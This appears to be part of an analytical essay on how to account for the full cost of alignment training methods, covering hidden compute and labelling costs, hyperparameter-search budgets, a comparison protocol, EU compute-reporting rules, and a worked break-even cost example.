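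Each ratio is correct for some team, but the ratios share two weaknesses. The SFT result at 2 million prompts is an extrapolation, and the FLOP figures assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the experiment used an 8-billion-parameter one.

Reused datasets raise the same problem. Mahadik and colleagues trained on 258,622 public preference pairs, and their total of 11,849 GPU-hours excludes the work of producing those pairs. This omission is reasonable in a study of DPO settings but would be unfair in a comparison with a method whose users had to buy their own labels. Using a downloaded reward model can hide labelling costs in the same way, since someone paid for the comparisons used to train it.

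The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to report two totals for each method, one for a team that can reuse the same models and data and one for a team that has to recreate them. The first is usually more relevant when the models and data are public. A hospital that needs preference data from doctors can't download it, so the second total is more relevant there.

### Failed runs, undisclosed labels and changing prices

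Researchers also leave out some of their own compute. Mahadik and colleagues exclude jobs that crashed or that they cancelled, and when they had to repeat an evaluation, they count only the last completed job. They state these rules clearly, which few papers do, but a team should still budget for more compute than the total they report.

They also exclude SFT. Each SFT run went through about 3.9 million examples, compared with 259,000 pairs for a DPO run on their main dataset. By the earlier FLOP counts, an SFT run took five to six times as much compute as a DPO run if the texts were about equally long. The team did five SFT runs for each Qwen3 model and 10 to 18 DPO runs on the main dataset, so the excluded SFT probably took more compute than those DPO runs.

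Even completed runs are easy to omit if they didn't produce the final model. At 8 billion parameters, the 15 DPO settings took 1,578 GPU-hours to train and another 500 to evaluate. Each training run took about 105 GPU-hours on average, so a paper that reported only the final model's training run would leave out about 95% of the compute used for training and evaluation.

Only some failures count against the method. If training diverges because the method is unstable, other users should expect to need the same extra compute. A broken network cable could interrupt training with any method, although long runs on many GPUs are more exposed to such faults. Reporting the failed GPU-hours separately, with their causes, lets readers decide which to include.

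Papers often omit the price of labels. Raghavendra and colleagues measured their main budgets in examples because developers seldom disclose what they pay annotators and API prices change quickly. Readers could apply their own prices if papers also reported the minutes spent per label and the annotators' qualifications.

Dollar figures can go out of date quickly. In Lee and colleagues' estimate for AI feedback, the 1,660 input tokens for each label cost about 5 cents at GPT-4's 2023 price. At the GPT-4o price that Raghavendra and colleagues cite for February 2025, \$2.50 per million tokens, the same text would cost 0.4 cents. The ratio of human to AI prices could therefore have changed twelvefold while the amount of text and human work stayed the same.

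A product used in a cost comparison may later be withdrawn. By June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had retired both models used in its distillation experiment from its training service and updated the recipe to use newer ones. Future readers can still compare token counts and FLOP, but they can't buy the same run from that service.

### Training for ability and alignment together

Post-training often improves ability and alignment in the same run, so the developer has no separate cost figure for alignment. Suppose a run on mathematics and safety examples takes 100,000 GPU-hours, while training for mathematics alone would take 90,000 and training for safety alone would take 35,000. The incremental cost of alignment is the 10,000 GPU-hours the developer would save by leaving it out, and its stand-alone cost is 35,000. The two differ because some of the training, such as learning to take turns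 in a conversation, serves both purposes.

Neither the incremental costs nor the stand-alone costs add up to the total. The incremental cost of mathematics is 65,000 GPU-hours, which brings the sum of the two incremental costs to 75,000 and leaves 25,000 unassigned. The stand-alone costs add up to 125,000 because both include the shared work. Dividing the total in proportion to the number of examples would produce figures that add up, but they wouldn't show how much compute a developer would save or need.

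The right measure depends on the decision. A developer that will train for mathematics anyway should use the incremental cost to decide whether to add safety training, while a company that has bought a capable model without safety training should use the stand-alone cost.

Methods that change pretraining can take far more compute to adopt after pretraining is finished. Training on the documents that Tice and colleagues added took only about 200 extra GPU-hours, but repeating a finished pretraining run to include them would take about 20,000.

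Some costs arise only because a developer wants two things at once. Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions. Training on new knowledge tends to damage instruction following, so such a model needs further training to repair it. The repair would be unnecessary if the company dropped either requirement. If learning the documents takes 60 GPU-hours and the repair takes 20, dropping the document requirement saves 80 GPU-hours and dropping the instruction-following requirement saves 20. These incremental costs add up to 100 GPU-hours, more than the 80 actually used.

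To measure an incremental cost properly, a developer has to train a second model without the alignment part and tune it separately. Few developers would do this for their largest model. They could do it for a small one, but alignment's share of the cost might change with model size, so I would treat any figure for a large joint run as a range.

### What is the expected best score after $k$ trials?

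A method's cost includes the search for good settings, so its quality should be reported for a given amount of searching. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score after $k$ random trials. If one trial has probability $F(v)$ of scoring at most $v$, the best of $k$ independent trials scores at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^k$, because all $k$ trials must score at most $v$.

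In practice, researchers run $B$ trials and estimate the curve from their scores, without training anything more. With the scores in order from $v_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $v_{(B)}$, the highest, the estimate is

$$\hat{E}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^k\right]$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average when $k$ is greater than 1. The formula treats the $k$ trials as draws with replacement, so it can count one trial twice and miss the best one. Their correction averages the best score over every possible set of $k$ different trials:

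$$\hat{U}_k = \sum_{i=k}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{B}{k}}\, v_{(i)}$$

Suppose method X scores 58, 60, 61 and 61 in four trials, while method Y scores 46, 54, 62 and 70. For $k = 2$, Y's trials form six pairs. The better score is 54 in one pair, 62 in two and 70 in three, for an average of 64.7.

| Trials | X, corrected | Y, corrected | Y, original formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
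| 2 | 60.8 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| 4 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 66.9 |

X is better for a team that can run only one trial, and Y is better with two or more. But if each trial of Y takes twice as much compute as a trial of X, a team with enough compute for two trials of X can run Y only once, and X still leads by 60.8 to 58.0. With enough compute for four trials of X, the team can run Y twice, and Y leads by 64.7 to 61.0.

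Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real experiments on classifying film reviews by sentiment. A simple statistical model had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network did better with more. In another experiment, they compared three ways to represent words, and the best one changed as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days. They also estimated that matching one published question-answering result would take 55 trials, or about 18 GPU-days, a figure the original paper hadn't reported.

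Four trials would be far too few in practice. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) found that even with 25 trials, two samples from the same experiments led to opposite conclusions about which of two classifiers was better. Calculating error bars in the usual way, by resampling the trials, doesn't fix this. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 trials, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by $k = 20$. Lourie and colleagues developed bands that contain the whole curve with the stated probability. As a rough guide, they call the evidence strong if the two methods' bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve.

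The formulas require random search, in which each trial is independent, so they don't apply to adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings. In simulations by Mahadik and colleagues, some adaptive methods found better settings than random search when the budget was large, but none did detectably better when there was only enough compute for about two full runs. A team could use random search to compare methods and adaptive search to tune the one it chooses.

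Neither formula predicts beyond the trials already run. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) proposes a law for extrapolating further, based on the simple shape of the scores near the best settings. The paper tests the law only on pretraining, SFT and image classification, so it may not carry over to preference training or reinforcement learning.

### A sound protocol

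Before training, researchers should choose one starting model for both methods, set a quality target that includes the ability the model has to keep, and fix the range of settings to search for each method. Both methods should get the same tuning budget, measured in GPU-hours or dollars rather than trials, and it should cover evaluation.

Even equal tuning budgets don't make a comparison perfectly fair. As Dodge and colleagues note, people have used some methods for years and know roughly where the good settings are, and nobody can say how much earlier experimentation that knowledge took. If the budgets differ, a win for the method with the smaller budget is still informative, because giving it more trials wouldn't change the conclusion, whereas a win for the other method may be due to its larger budget.

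After the search, researchers should retrain the model with the chosen setting and several new seeds, then test it on data they didn't use for tuning. Otherwise they will report the luckiest trial. Li's experiments showed that five seeds may not be enough.

Researchers should repeat the comparison at several budgets and plot each method's quality against its cost. Readers can then see what each method costs at the same quality, or that one of them never reaches it.

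Such a study can be affordable. Suppose each method gets nine trials and five final runs at each of three lengths, a quarter, half and all of the full training length. Together these equal $14 \times 1.75$, or 24.5, full runs. At 105 GPU-hours per full run, as for the 8-billion-parameter model above, each method takes about 2,600 GPU-hours, or \$7,700 at \$3 an hour, plus evaluation. Methods that need new human labels at each budget would cost far more to test.

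A paper comparing methods should list physical quantities as well as dollar costs: labels, hours of human work, GPU-hours and type of GPU, tokens processed by outside models, and extra compute per query. Papers used to omit much of this information. Among 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 14% the running time.

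No widely used standard seems to exist yet for the full cost of an alignment method. The nearest recent rules come from the European Commission (2025), whose guidelines for general-purpose AI models have an annex on training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This is a useful precedent for counting a teacher model's compute, but the definition doesn't cover human labels and presumably excludes discarded trials and evaluations.

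Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes two permitted ways to estimate compute: tracking GPU use and counting operations from the model's architecture. Converting GPU use into FLOP requires an estimate of how busy the chips were, which is difficult for reinforcement learning because the chips are idle so much of the time.

Under the rules, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It then has to document only the compute and data it added. Post-training Olmo 3.1 Think took about 22% of its pretraining GPU-hours, so even that would probably fall below the threshold. Most companies that only align an existing model would therefore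 have nothing to report under this rule.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, two methods start from the same model and reach the same quality, including the same rate of harmful answers. The compute for each method includes tuning.

| Method and item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human comparisons | 50,000 | \$5 each | \$250,000 |
| A: compute | 500 GPU-hours | \$2.50 an hour | \$1,250 |
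| B: AI labels | 500,000 | \$0.01 each | \$5,000 |
| B: compute | 5,000 GPU-hours | \$2.50 an hour | \$12,500 |
| B: human auditing | 800 hours | \$100 an hour | \$80,000 |
| B: serving | 2% more compute per query | – | 2% of serving costs |

Method A costs \$251,250 before release and method B costs \$97,500. B takes ten times as much compute, but human auditing makes up 82% of its initial cost. B also adds 2% to the cost of serving users, so its advantage shrinks as people use the model. The costs are equal when the model's serving costs, without the extra 2%, reach

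$$\frac{251{,}250 - 97{,}500}{0.02} = 7{,}687{,}500$$

dollars, or about \$7.7 million. B is cheaper below that amount and A is cheaper above it. A small research model might never reach that level of use, while a popular assistant would pass it quickly.

The answer is very sensitive to some of the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Serving costs at which A becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | \$7.7 million |
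| Human comparisons cost \$10 | \$20.2 million |
| Human comparisons cost \$1 | A is cheaper from the start |
| Auditing takes twice as long | \$3.7 million |
| B adds 1% to serving costs instead of 2% | \$15.4 million |
| The team trains a second model with the same labels | \$3.1 million |

At \$1 per comparison, A costs \$51,250 before release, and B never becomes cheaper. B starts out cheaper only if a comparison costs more than about \$1.93. Both \$1 and \$5 fall within the range Lambert gives for human preferences, so readers couldn't tell which method was cheaper from a paper that didn't report the label price.

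The last row assumes that both labelled datasets still work for the second model, but that B needs a new audit. A then costs another \$1,250 and B another \$92,500. If both methods needed entirely new labels, the break-even point would double to \$15.4 million for the two models together.

The physical quantities matter because a fall in the price of compute can change which method is cheaper. If serving a query costs one cent, the break-even point of \$7.7 million pays for about 770 million queries. If all compute prices halve, the break-even point rises only slightly, to about \$8.0 million, but that pays for about 1.6 billion queries. A team that expects a billion queries should therefore choose A at the old prices and B at the new ones.
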